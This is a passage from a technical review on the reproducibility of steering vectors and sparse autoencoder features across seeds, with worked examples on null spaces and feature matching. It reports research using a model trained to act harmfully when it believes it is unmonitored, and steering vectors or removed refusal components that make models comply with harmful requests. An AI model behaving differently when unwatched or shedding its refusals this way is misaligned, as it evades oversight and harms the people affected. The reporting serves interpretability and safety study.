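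Finally, later layers can turn different inputs into the same state. For example, if a later layer computes the larger of two coordinates, adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to an activation of (0, 0) gives 1, although the two vectors are perpendicular. In a follow-up measurement on a prompt outside training, the layer 16 activations produced by different code vectors had high cosine similarities with one another, while those produced by randomly initialised vectors did not. The code vectors' effects therefore converge by layer 16 on that prompt, but the reason is unclear, since a shared direction, redundant directions or an unnatural state could each produce this similarity.

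Whichever explanation is right, limiting the length of vectors in ordinary training could make seeds agree better. The perpendicular vectors stopped working when the experimenter shrank them to length 7, so a limit on length would have ruled them out. As with the L2 penalty on a probe, some of the added agreement would come from the limit rather than from the model.

### Training on a single example

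The choice of training examples can matter even more than the seed when there is only one example. Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan (2025) trained steering vectors this way, either by raising the probability of a chosen reply or by lowering the probability of an unwanted one. Dunefsky summarises the results in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*

One test used a model trained to choose harmful actions when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it, and harmless actions otherwise. The best vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding it switched the model to the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it had behaved well, and subtracting it switched the model to the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where it had behaved badly.

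Opposite effects from adding and subtracting a vector are better evidence that its direction is meaningful than an effect from only one of them. An earlier difference-of-means vector failed this test because adding it and subtracting it both led to harmful choices. The same test would be useful for the code vectors. If subtracting a code vector made the model less likely to write code when asked, it would be harder to argue that the vector just pushes the model into an unnatural state.

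The results depended heavily on the training example. Dunefsky and Cohan trained 24 vectors with the same settings to stop Gemma-2-2B-it from refusing harmful requests. The best vector succeeded on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three of the 24 succeeded on more than 70%. Half of the vectors were trained to raise the probability of a compliant reply and half to lower the probability of a refusal, so the difference in objective may account for some of the spread.

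Training on one example leaves the vector poorly determined. If the target text has 20 tokens, the loss depends on 20 probabilities, while the vector for this model has 2,304 entries. For small changes to the vector, at most 20 independent directions affect those probabilities, and the example does not constrain the vector along the rest. Those other directions may still matter on other prompts. This is one way two vectors can fit their own examples equally well but perform very differently.

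Training on more examples reduces this freedom, and a few dozen can be enough for a good effect. In the image-generation experiments, 64 distinct prompts were enough to fit vectors for drawing legible text. Dunefsky suggests adding noise to the activations during training, which should favour vectors that work under slightly different conditions. He also recommends testing a vector on a few held-out prompts before relying on it. He and Cohan chose the settings for one Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vector this way, and it then succeeded on 93.1% of the test requests.

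### Splitting a steering vector into parts

Gradient descent can also split an existing steering vector into several directions. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, matched each activation from one set of texts with the most similar activation from a contrasting set and subtracted one from the other. They trained an SAE with 16 features on these differences. Language-model judges labelled each feature by its effect on the steered model's answers and discarded features that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive.

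Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the procedure with one other seed, for two datasets, two models and two layers of each model. Both seeds gave broadly the same themes. For medical texts, both gave features for cell signalling, disease, treatment and research. The features varied in number and detail. In total, 36 survived under the first seed and 43 under the second. For medical texts in the earlier layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the count rose from four to six.

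The second seed also reproduced part of a practical result. The difference of means between unsafe and safe answers contained a component for refusing requests, and removing it made the steered model comply more often. In the earlier layer of Qwen2.5-7B, removing it raised a score for harmful compliance from 0.057 to 0.352 with the first seed and from 0.096 to 0.373 with the second. But in the later layer of Llama3.1-8B, the judges found a refusal feature only with the first seed.

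The comparison uses labels rather than cosines, and the code vectors show that perpendicular directions can get the same label. It also does not isolate the effect of the SAE's starting weights. The unsteered Qwen model's score changed from 0.018 to 0.028 between the runs, so the second seed must also have changed something outside the SAE, such as the generated answers or the choice of test prompts. Hiramatsu and colleagues describe the decomposition as not unique.

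## Is there one true direction behind the different answers?

Perpendicular vectors can make a model write code, and Braun's vectors from different types of prompt steered about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that such cases are unavoidable, because a steering vector's effect on the outputs never determines the vector. They call a steering vector v identifiable if no other vector, apart from multiples of v, gives the same outputs on every prompt and at every strength. Two vectors v and v′ are equivalent if

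F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′) for every prompt x and every strength α,

where h(x) is the activation at the chosen layer and F is the rest of the model. F returns logits, the raw scores that the model converts into a probability for each possible next token.

### The null-space argument

The argument replaces F with a linear approximation. The Jacobian J has one row for each logit and one column for each entry of the activation, and it gives the rate at which each logit changes with each activation entry. For small α, adding αv to the activation changes the logits by about αJv. If n is in the null space of J, meaning Jn = 0, then v + n has the same effect as v under this approximation, because J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv. The same is true for every multiple of n, so a single null direction gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

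Suppose the activation has three entries, the model has two logits, and the rows of J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The vector v = (1, 0, 0) raises the first logit by 1 and doesn't change the second. The vector n = (1, 1, −1) is in the null space of J, so v − n = (0, −1, 1) has the same effect as v, even though it is perpendicular to v. The vector v − 2n = (−1, −2, 2) also has the same effect, and it points more than 90 degrees away from v.

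Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A, and undoing this in the next layer's weights, changes the direction v to Av but leaves the outputs unchanged. The result is a different network, however, and they acknowledge that the argument has no practical bearing on a model whose weights are frozen.

Their definition of equivalence compares only outputs, although they assume that the researcher can also see the activations. The activations alone determine a difference of means, so two teams that compute it from enough examples of the same kind will agree even if J has a large null space. Their argument limits what we can infer about a vector's direction from its effect, which matters most for vectors trained by gradient descent.

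### Does a real model have a null space?

J does not necessarily have a null space. An appendix gives typical sizes of 50,000 logits and 4,000 activation entries, so J has more rows than columns, and a change in any activation direction could affect the logits. J has a null space only if its rank (the number of independent directions that affect the logits) is below 4,000. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the effective rank to be much lower, but they did not measure the null space.

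Effective rank counts the singular values above some threshold. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related measure, stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. It treats a language model as a linear map by freezing the nonlinear parts at their values for one input, and finds that the stable rank of the map from the input to a given layer falls steadily with depth. But a matrix can have a low stable rank and no null space. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 has a stable rank of 1.0001, yet a long enough vector along the weak direction still changes the output. Steering vectors that differ only along weak directions are therefore nearly, but not exactly, equivalent at modest lengths.

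J also differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a second prompt has a Jacobian with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Then v changes the logits by (1, 0), while v − n changes them by (1, −1). Each Jacobian has a null direction, but they don't share one, so two prompts are enough to distinguish the vectors. Two vectors are exactly equivalent across prompts only if their difference lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume such a common null space in an appendix on why more data would not help.

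That assumption is strong. Another appendix puts the null space at 20–25% of the dimensions, or at most 1,000 out of 4,000. Two randomly oriented 1,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space share no direction, so a common null space would require the Jacobians to share a lot of structure. They may share some, since every prompt goes through the same weights.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared Jacobians from a middle layer to the last layer in four open models, using prompts that ranged from news to Python code. The average Jacobian's singular values differed noticeably from those of the Jacobians for individual prompts. Averaging can also hide a direction's effects. If a direction raises a logit by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, it is in the null space of the average Jacobian even though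 it affects every prompt. Ostrow and colleagues measure how consistent a direction's effect is across prompts with context coherence, which is the size of the average response divided by the average size of the responses. It is 0 in this example, and 1 for a direction that has the same effect on every prompt. A search for a common null space should therefore require a small response on each prompt, not just a small average.

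The linear approximation also fails at useful steering strengths. For example, if an output equals a + b², its Jacobian at (0, 0) is (1, 0), so b is a null direction, but moving b by 2 changes the output by 4. Venkatesh and Kurapath restrict their proof to the linear approximation, so it does not establish the equivalence at every α that their definition requires.

### What the experiments measured

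Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness and humour in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then altered v by adding a random vector perpendicular to it, and compared text generated with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. They scored each text for the trait from 0 to 1 using a word-based rule.

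They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. They also steered with the random vector alone and report the resulting trait score as a percentage of the score with v. The table gives the results with ten random vectors per trait.

| Trait | Cohen's d, Qwen | Cohen's d, Llama | Random vector alone, Qwen | Random vector alone, Llama |
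|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.075 | 0.096 | 100.4% | 96.8% |
| Politeness | 0.092 | 0.085 | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| Humour | 0.072 | 0.119 | 100.5% | 95.9% |

The small values of d may only mean that the altered vector was close to the original, v. The procedure kept the altered vector's length close to that of v, but adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length. If the altered vector is at most 5% longer than v, the added vector is at most a third as long as v, and the cosine between v and the altered vector is at least 0.95. An appendix says the added vector has length 1 but doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 7, like the original code vector, the cosine would be 0.99.

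The results for the random vector alone are harder to reconcile with the theory. A vector in the null space should do nothing by itself, yet the random vectors matched v almost exactly. Most likely, v hardly changed the scores either. In a separate test at several strengths, the formality scores with the two vectors differed by less than 0.023 in both models. The paper describes this as under 2.5%, so the scores must have been around 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath also mention ceiling effects. If unsteered text scores 0.88 and v raises this to 0.90, a vector with no effect will reach 98% of the score with v. It would be fairer to subtract the unsteered score from both scores before taking the ratio.

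Venkatesh and Kurapath found larger differences when they repeated the comparison on four kinds of prompt, including medical and legal topics. All 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type gave a d between 0.21 and 0.63. They read these as small effects that confirm the equivalence, but every value is above their own threshold of 0.2, so all 24 count against equivalence.

Another test compares logits directly, using random vectors of the same length as v. The ratio R is the change in the logits from adding a perpendicular vector v⊥ to v, divided by the change from replacing v with a random vector r. R ranged from 0.49 to 0.90, and they take values below 1 as support for their theory. But any matrix that scales all directions equally would also give a value below 1. In the linear approximation, the change in the logits is J times the change in the vector. The numerator is then the size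 of Jv⊥, which would be 0 if v⊥ were in the null space of J, and the denominator is the size of J(v − r). Since v and r are nearly perpendicular and equally long, v − r is about √2 times as long as v⊥. The expected ratio for such a matrix, which has no null space, is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the six reported values average 0.70.

The algebra is correct when a common null space exists, but these experiments do not show that one does. The perpendicular code vectors are better evidence that many directions can steer a model, because they had a large effect that was visible in the output. Their effect doesn't require a null space, since two vectors can change thousands of logits in different ways and still both make the model produce Python.

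### Steering, detecting and what the model uses

The "one true direction" could mean the direction that changes the model's behaviour, the one that best detects the concept, or the one the model itself uses. These can be three different directions, even in a tiny model.

Suppose an activation has entries a, b and c, and the output is a + 5c. In ordinary text, a and b both rise by 1 when the concept is present, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in a and only 0.1 in b. The entry c is always 0.

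The most efficient steering vector is proportional to (1, 0, 5), because c has the strongest effect on the output. The best linear detector weights each entry by its signal divided by its noise variance, which gives (1, 100, 0), so it relies almost entirely on b. In ordinary text, the concept affects the output only through a, so the direction the model uses is (1, 0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 1, 0), which combines a with b, an entry that has no effect on the output. With unlimited data, all four vectors would be reproducible, but they would still differ from one another.

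In real models, too, how much a direction influences the output seems to be separate from how much the activations naturally vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues analyse the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method that uses an average Jacobian to find a direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. They cite a finding that sparse combinations of these directions never account for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. They also prove that a direction's influence on the output does not determine how much of the variance it explains.

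Research on the linear representation hypothesis also separates some of these questions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a measurement version, in which a linear probe can read the concept, from an intervention version, in which adding a vector can change it. Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims with different standards for when two representations are the same. If adding n doesn't change the output, v and v + n are the same steering vector when only outputs matter, but they are different in a study of activations.

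One vector can determine another that points in a different direction. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reviews the framework of Park and colleagues (2024), who studied the last layer of a language model. In that layer, each token's logit is the dot product of the activation with a vector called the token's unembedding. For a concept such as male versus female, the difference between the unembeddings of paired words gives a direction γ for reading the concept. A causal inner product then gives the direction λ for changing the concept from γ. This inner product measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular.

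In one version, λ = C⁻¹γ, where C is the covariance of the unembeddings across the vocabulary. If C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and γ is (1, 1), then λ is (0.25, 1). λ and γ are 31 degrees apart, but anyone who knows C can compute one from the other. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues found such linear representations for a wide range of concepts in LLaMA-2. The framework covers the last layer and concepts expressed by pairs of words, so it doesn't provide the same conversion for honesty in a middle layer.

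### Constraints that pick out one direction

Adding a constraint can make the answer unique, but different constraints give different vectors. In the three-entry example of the null space, every vector of the form (1, 0, 0) + t(1, 1, −1) has the same effect on the outputs, so the outputs can't be used to choose between them. The shortest is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), and the one with the fewest nonzero entries (the sparsest) is (1, 0, 0). These two are 35 degrees apart.

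A minimum-length rule has a simple solution when the goal is to raise one token's logit. If u is the token's unembedding, adjusted for the model's final normalisation, and J now maps to the last layer's activation, then adding v raises the logit by u·Jv, which equals (Jᵀu)·v. For a fixed length of v, this is largest when v points along Jᵀu. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that when J is averaged over many contexts, Jᵀu is the direction that raises the average logit fastest for small steps. So there is a unique most efficient direction on average. In the a, b, c model, however, the same rule would choose a vector dominated by c, which never varies in ordinary text.

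Measuring length against natural variation avoids this problem. If Σ is the covariance of ordinary activations and g is the gradient of the output, the shortest vector that produces a given change in the output points along Σg. Any movement along c has infinite length because c never varies. If the concept is present half the time, Σg is (1.25, 0.25, 0), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the entry the model uses. The small remaining error comes from a and b varying together.

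Assuming that v is sparse gives a stronger theoretical guarantee, but the assumption is harder to justify. An appendix by Venkatesh and Kurapath gives conditions under which choosing the vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values recovers a sparse v. The main condition is that J roughly preserves the lengths of all sparse vectors, and they warn that this typically fails for Jacobians of neural networks unless the researcher chooses the prompts carefully. There is also no general reason for a concept to use only a few entries of an activation. It is more plausible that a concept uses only a few SAE features, though the SAE's dictionary can change with the seed.

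The same appendix covers independent component analysis, which recovers directions if the activations mix statistically independent factors and at most one factor is normally distributed. Formality and politeness are unlikely to be independent, as the appendix notes. Data from varied settings can also rule out directions whose relation to the concept changes between settings, but more than one direction may remain.

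Using several layers helps only if they add new evidence. If a vector n is null at one layer, the vector it produces at the next layer is null too. This follows from the chain rule. If M is the Jacobian of the next layer and K is the Jacobian from there to the logits, then the full Jacobian is J = KM, so Jn = 0 implies K(Mn) = 0. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest instead that a null vector will generally stop being null after it passes through the next layer. Comparing Mn with natural activations at the next layer does add evidence, because a component that doesn't affect the outputs may still produce activations there that ordinary text never does.

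Swapping natural values gives the most direct evidence about which direction the model uses. The researcher takes two ordinary inputs, one with the concept and one without. They replace one activation's component along a candidate direction with the other's and check whether the output changes accordingly. In the a, b, c model, swapping a changes the output, while swapping b or c alone does not.

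This test can still go wrong for a direction such as (0, 1, 1)/√2, which combines an entry the model ignores with one that never varies. If we take an input with b = 0 and replace its component along this direction with that of an input with b = 1, we add (0, 0.5, 0.5) to the activation, and the output rises by 2.5. The concept normally raises the output by only 1, and through a different entry. The error is detectable because the swap sets c to 0.5, a value it never takes in ordinary text. A swapping test should therefore also check that the altered activations look natural.

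### The case for a privileged direction

Some evidence favours a special direction for some concepts. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed the same way, and when the resulting vector separated the two groups of activations well. We would expect neither result if the direction of natural variation were unrelated to how the later layers respond. Braun attributes steering failures to behaviours that a straight line approximates poorly.

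The seven prompt types also tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so their vectors may have a useful component in common, even where the cosines between them are low. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.66 with one true direction, and the rest of each is unrelated, the cosine between them will be 0.44. That was the upper limit for Braun's two instruction-based prompt types. The steering vectors for image generation in the previous section also had a common component, because training had added nearly the same direction to both, but one still contained its starting vector.

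Ostrow and colleagues offer a possible reason for a common component. They trained small two-layer transformers to track a hidden state that a preceding key inverted half the time, so the ideal solution had a context coherence of zero for that state. The transformers' coherence was much higher, and they suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing features the same way across contexts. Such a bias would help one direction keep its effect from prompt to prompt. It could also make null spaces overlap, so a concept might have one direction that matters and many vectors that can be added to it without changing its effect.

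Other concepts have no single direction. If a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday are 154 degrees apart, so a vector that moves Monday forward by one day would push Thursday almost backwards. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the curve of natural activations moves the output distribution smoothly from the starting value to the target. The curve is the stable object for such a concept, and the right direction depends on where the activation already is.

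## How many sparse autoencoder features reappear under another seed?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features, and a second run with a different seed may find only some of them again. Published figures for that share range from under 2% to over 80%, partly because researchers count matches differently and partly because some kinds of SAE are more consistent than others.

### Matching the features of two runs

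Comparing two dictionaries requires pairing up their features. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other run, while the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose one run has features A and B, the other has X and Y, and a feature counts as shared if its cosine similarity with its match is above 0.7. The cosines are 0.95 for A and X, 0.8 for B and X, 0.2 for A and Y, and 0.3 for B and Y. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with X, so both count as shared. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with X and B with Y, because 0.95 + 0.3 is more than 0.8 + 0.2, and only A counts as shared.

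In real dictionaries, the two methods rarely give different matches. Paulo and Belrose found nearly the same share of matches with either method, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two sets of matched features overlapped by 98%.

The choice of vectors to compare matters more. Each SAE feature has a decoder direction and a vector of encoder weights. Gerasimov's team compares only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose match the encoders and decoders separately, and they call a feature shared only if both matchings give the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, measured agreement both ways on the small language model Pythia-70M. With ordinary training, just under 10% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter test.

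The threshold is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose chose it because their pairs fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Since 0.72 is barely above the threshold, some features are not counted even though both matchings found the same counterpart.

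### Nine runs on identical data

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a middle layer of Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens of the model's training text. Two runs that differed only in their starting weights shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

They then trained more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each other run, only about 1% (0.58 to the eighth power) would go unmatched in all eight. So features must differ greatly in how reproducible they are. The number of features found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

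SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features per token shared a smaller proportion of their features across seeds. Longer training increased the overlap. The overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last.

On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more features in common across seeds than TopK SAEs did. A ReLU SAE sets negative coefficients to zero, and the L1 penalty grows with the sum of the coefficients, which pushes small ones to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest coefficients for each token.

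Researchers who use ready-made SAEs can easily overlook the seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They warn that an earlier success in matching features between the collection's SAEs for neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

### Reappearance rates over 96 runs

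Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. This let them estimate each feature's reappearance rate from 95 comparisons, whereas two runs show only whether a feature has a match. The mean rate was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The paper calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%, meaning at most four of the 95 other runs. The table compares several types of SAE, all with 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

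| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

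The ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct the activations least accurately. Their poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features per token explains nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, but has about a ninth as many unstable features. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK and needs a smaller increase in active features. With 93 active features, it matches the reconstruction of TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

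The unstable share also varies with the layer and the model. For TopK SAEs, it fell from 21.9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% in layer 10, and was 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. Dictionary size had no consistent effect. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. The lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in larger dictionaries therefore doesn't hold in general.

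As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, hardly any features were stable, so the high reappearance rates in the trained model are not a by-product of the matching method.

### Why 30% shared and 10% unstable do not conflict

The 30% of features shared between two runs should be compared with the mean reappearance rate of 75%, which is the share of features a single comparison would match on average. The 30% figure doesn't imply that the other 70% are unstable, because an unstable feature has to be missing from at least 95% of runs. A feature that reappears in half of runs is not unstable, yet half of all single comparisons would count it as unshared.

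The 75% figure is still far above the 30%, and above the 42% for Pythia. Paulo and Belrose used dictionaries two to eight times larger, required the encoders to match as well, and studied different models and activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports figures in between, comparing only decoder directions in ten models up to the size of Llama-3.1-70B.

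| Source | Model | Features | Vectors compared | Share matched in one other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, TopK | 2,048–32,768 | Decoder | 47–66% |

On GPT-2 itself, Delisle and Tan found that 47% of features reappeared, even though they used the same decoder threshold as Gerasimov's team and a smaller dictionary. They trained on 5 million activations instead of a billion, which may explain the difference. Their ReLU SAEs shared about 78–85% of features in most of the same models, so a single percentage for SAEs in general would mean very little.

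### The dispute over consistency

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) consider this too pessimistic. They argue that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should report it for every SAE alongside reconstruction error. If the features change from run to run, researchers have to relabel them each time, and other teams can't replicate findings built on them. Consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders can't check the features against the data.

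The theoretical argument uses the spark condition, which requires that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activation. A dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 fails this condition for k = 2, because the activation (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two directions and a multiple of the third. If two dictionaries meet the condition and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, they must contain the same features, apart from order and scale.

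Practical SAEs fall far short of these requirements. The main TopK SAEs of Gerasimov's team leave 11% of the variance unexplained, so their reconstruction is far from exact. The theorem also requires a number of activations equal to k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For 64 active features out of 16,384, that is more than 10³⁶⁰. Far fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

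Song and colleagues also tested artificial data built from known features. With 16 true features and a dictionary of the same size, TopK features had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. They then gave a TopK SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones. The learned features still matched the true ones well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less closely (0.77). An SAE with more features than it needs can represent a true feature in several slightly different ways, which vary between runs, so low agreement doesn't always mean that the features are wrong.

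Their main result on a real model is a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This is the mean cosine between features paired by Hungarian matching, not the share of features above a threshold. The mean could be 0.80 because every pair has a cosine of 0.8, or because 71% of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.3. In one comparison they report, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of such pairs were in meaning, giving them 8.3 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

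The 0.80 is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues tried several training settings for each type of SAE and kept the most consistent one. They also rank TopK above ReLU, while the other three teams found the reverse. Rarely active features may explain part of this disagreement. The ReLU SAE that Song and colleagues trained had many features that were almost never active and seldom matched, which lowered its mean. Delisle and Tan exclude such features from their count.

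The two sides disagree less about the measurements than about what to do with them. Paulo and Belrose also found many features that recur, and a mean of 0.80 still leaves a substantial minority that don't. The case for reporting consistency seems strong either way, since anyone who bases a claim on a particular feature needs to know whether it would reappear. But high consistency doesn't by itself show that the features are the model's own, because the agreement may come from the training method, just as an L2 penalty can make probes agree.

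### Penalties on the coefficients

Some of the disagreement arises because, in many language models, a few activations are enormous and one direction accounts for most of the variance (97% in the GPT-2 layer that Delisle and Tan studied). TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their coefficients are, so there are many ways to rebuild the part of the activation along that direction.

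Suppose the activation's component along the dominant direction has size a. One feature pointing in that direction can rebuild it with a coefficient of a. Two features tilted 60 degrees from that direction, on opposite sides, can also rebuild it with a coefficient of a each, because their sideways parts cancel. Another run might learn a pair tilted at right angles to the first pair's tilt, and any feature from one pair would have a cosine of only 0.25 with any feature from the other.

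The features that researchers are most likely to study often fail to reappear under another seed. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

In the example, the pair of tilted features needs coefficients adding up to 2a, while the single aligned feature needs only a, so an L1 penalty favours the aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9% among the top 50 and from 45.8% to 57.3% across the whole dictionary, with almost no loss of reconstruction. Even with the penalty, tilted features made up 73% of the top 50, but different runs now mostly learned the same ones.

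If the penalty is too strong, the resulting agreement has little value. On Pythia-1.4B, the strongest penalty tested raised the share of features matched across the whole dictionary to 93%. But the number of active features per token fell from 64 to 8, and the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction rose from 23% to 54%.

Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then had a match. The share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction explains why the top features disagree but not why so many others do.

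### Penalties on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook added an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features that passed the strict encoder-and-decoder test from under 2% to about 35%. They count a feature as live if its encoder and decoder vectors still point in roughly similar directions after training.

The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary. With 40 active features per token, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. Training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features would test this, but they leave that to future work.

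Of 300 surviving features sampled, 115 had no valid automatic explanation, whereas all 300 from the ordinary SAE had one. Steering with the explained features succeeded in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. If the unexplained features are counted as failures, the success rate drops to 8.0% and most of the improvement disappears.

### Replacing the encoder

An SAE's encoder estimates all the coefficients in a single step, and its errors then affect how training adjusts the dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. For each activation x, their method searches for the non-negative coefficients a that minimise

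½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where the columns of W are the dictionary directions, b is a fixed offset and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. The search takes many small steps. The method then readjusts the nonzero coefficients without the penalty, which would otherwise leave them too small, and updates the dictionary. A further penalty discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

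On artificial data, the method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings tested. TopK SAEs averaged a cosine of 0.98 with 3,072 true features, but only 0.81 with 6,144 and 0.23 with 9,216. How well an SAE recovers the true features depends heavily on the setting, which helps explain why earlier tests disagreed. Across these experiments, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90.

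The gain on real models is smaller. Choi and colleagues compared their method with six types of SAE in 36 configurations, using three seeds for each. With their method, the mean cosine between matched features was 0.84, 17.6% above the average of the six but only 1.9% above the best. The gain was larger for the correlation between matched features' activations on the same inputs, which averaged 0.78, 13.3% above the strongest alternative.

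Searching for coefficients takes more computation during training, and the tests cover only small models with 768 numbers per activation. Removing the penalty on similar directions raised the method's agreement score on the image model CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 features were then near-copies of others. Consistency scores should therefore be reported with a count of duplicates.

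Gerasimov and colleagues tried giving more weight to reconstruction errors in low-variance directions, which reduced instability but made reconstruction much worse. They also tried tying features to typical examples from the training data, a method that works for image models, but couldn't get competitive reconstruction on text. Building a dictionary from the recurring features of several runs avoided this trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but required training several SAEs.

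### Data order and data volume

Most of these experiments hold the data order fixed, so they provide little evidence about its effect. The best available evidence comes from two separate GPT-2 experiments by Delisle and Tan. Two runs shared 46.6% of their features when the seed set both the starting weights and the data order, and 45.8% when the order was the same in every run. Changing the order as well therefore seems to add almost nothing to the disagreement. Order could still matter by itself, since different starting weights may already cause most of the disagreement that a new order would. A direct test would keep the starting weights fixed and change only the order.

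More training reduces the share of unstable features, but only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, this share fell early in training and then levelled off, at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, compared with 9.8% in their main experiment, which used a tenth of the data. The stable share was still rising, but more and more slowly. Every run used the same data, so the remaining disagreement can't come from differences in the sample.

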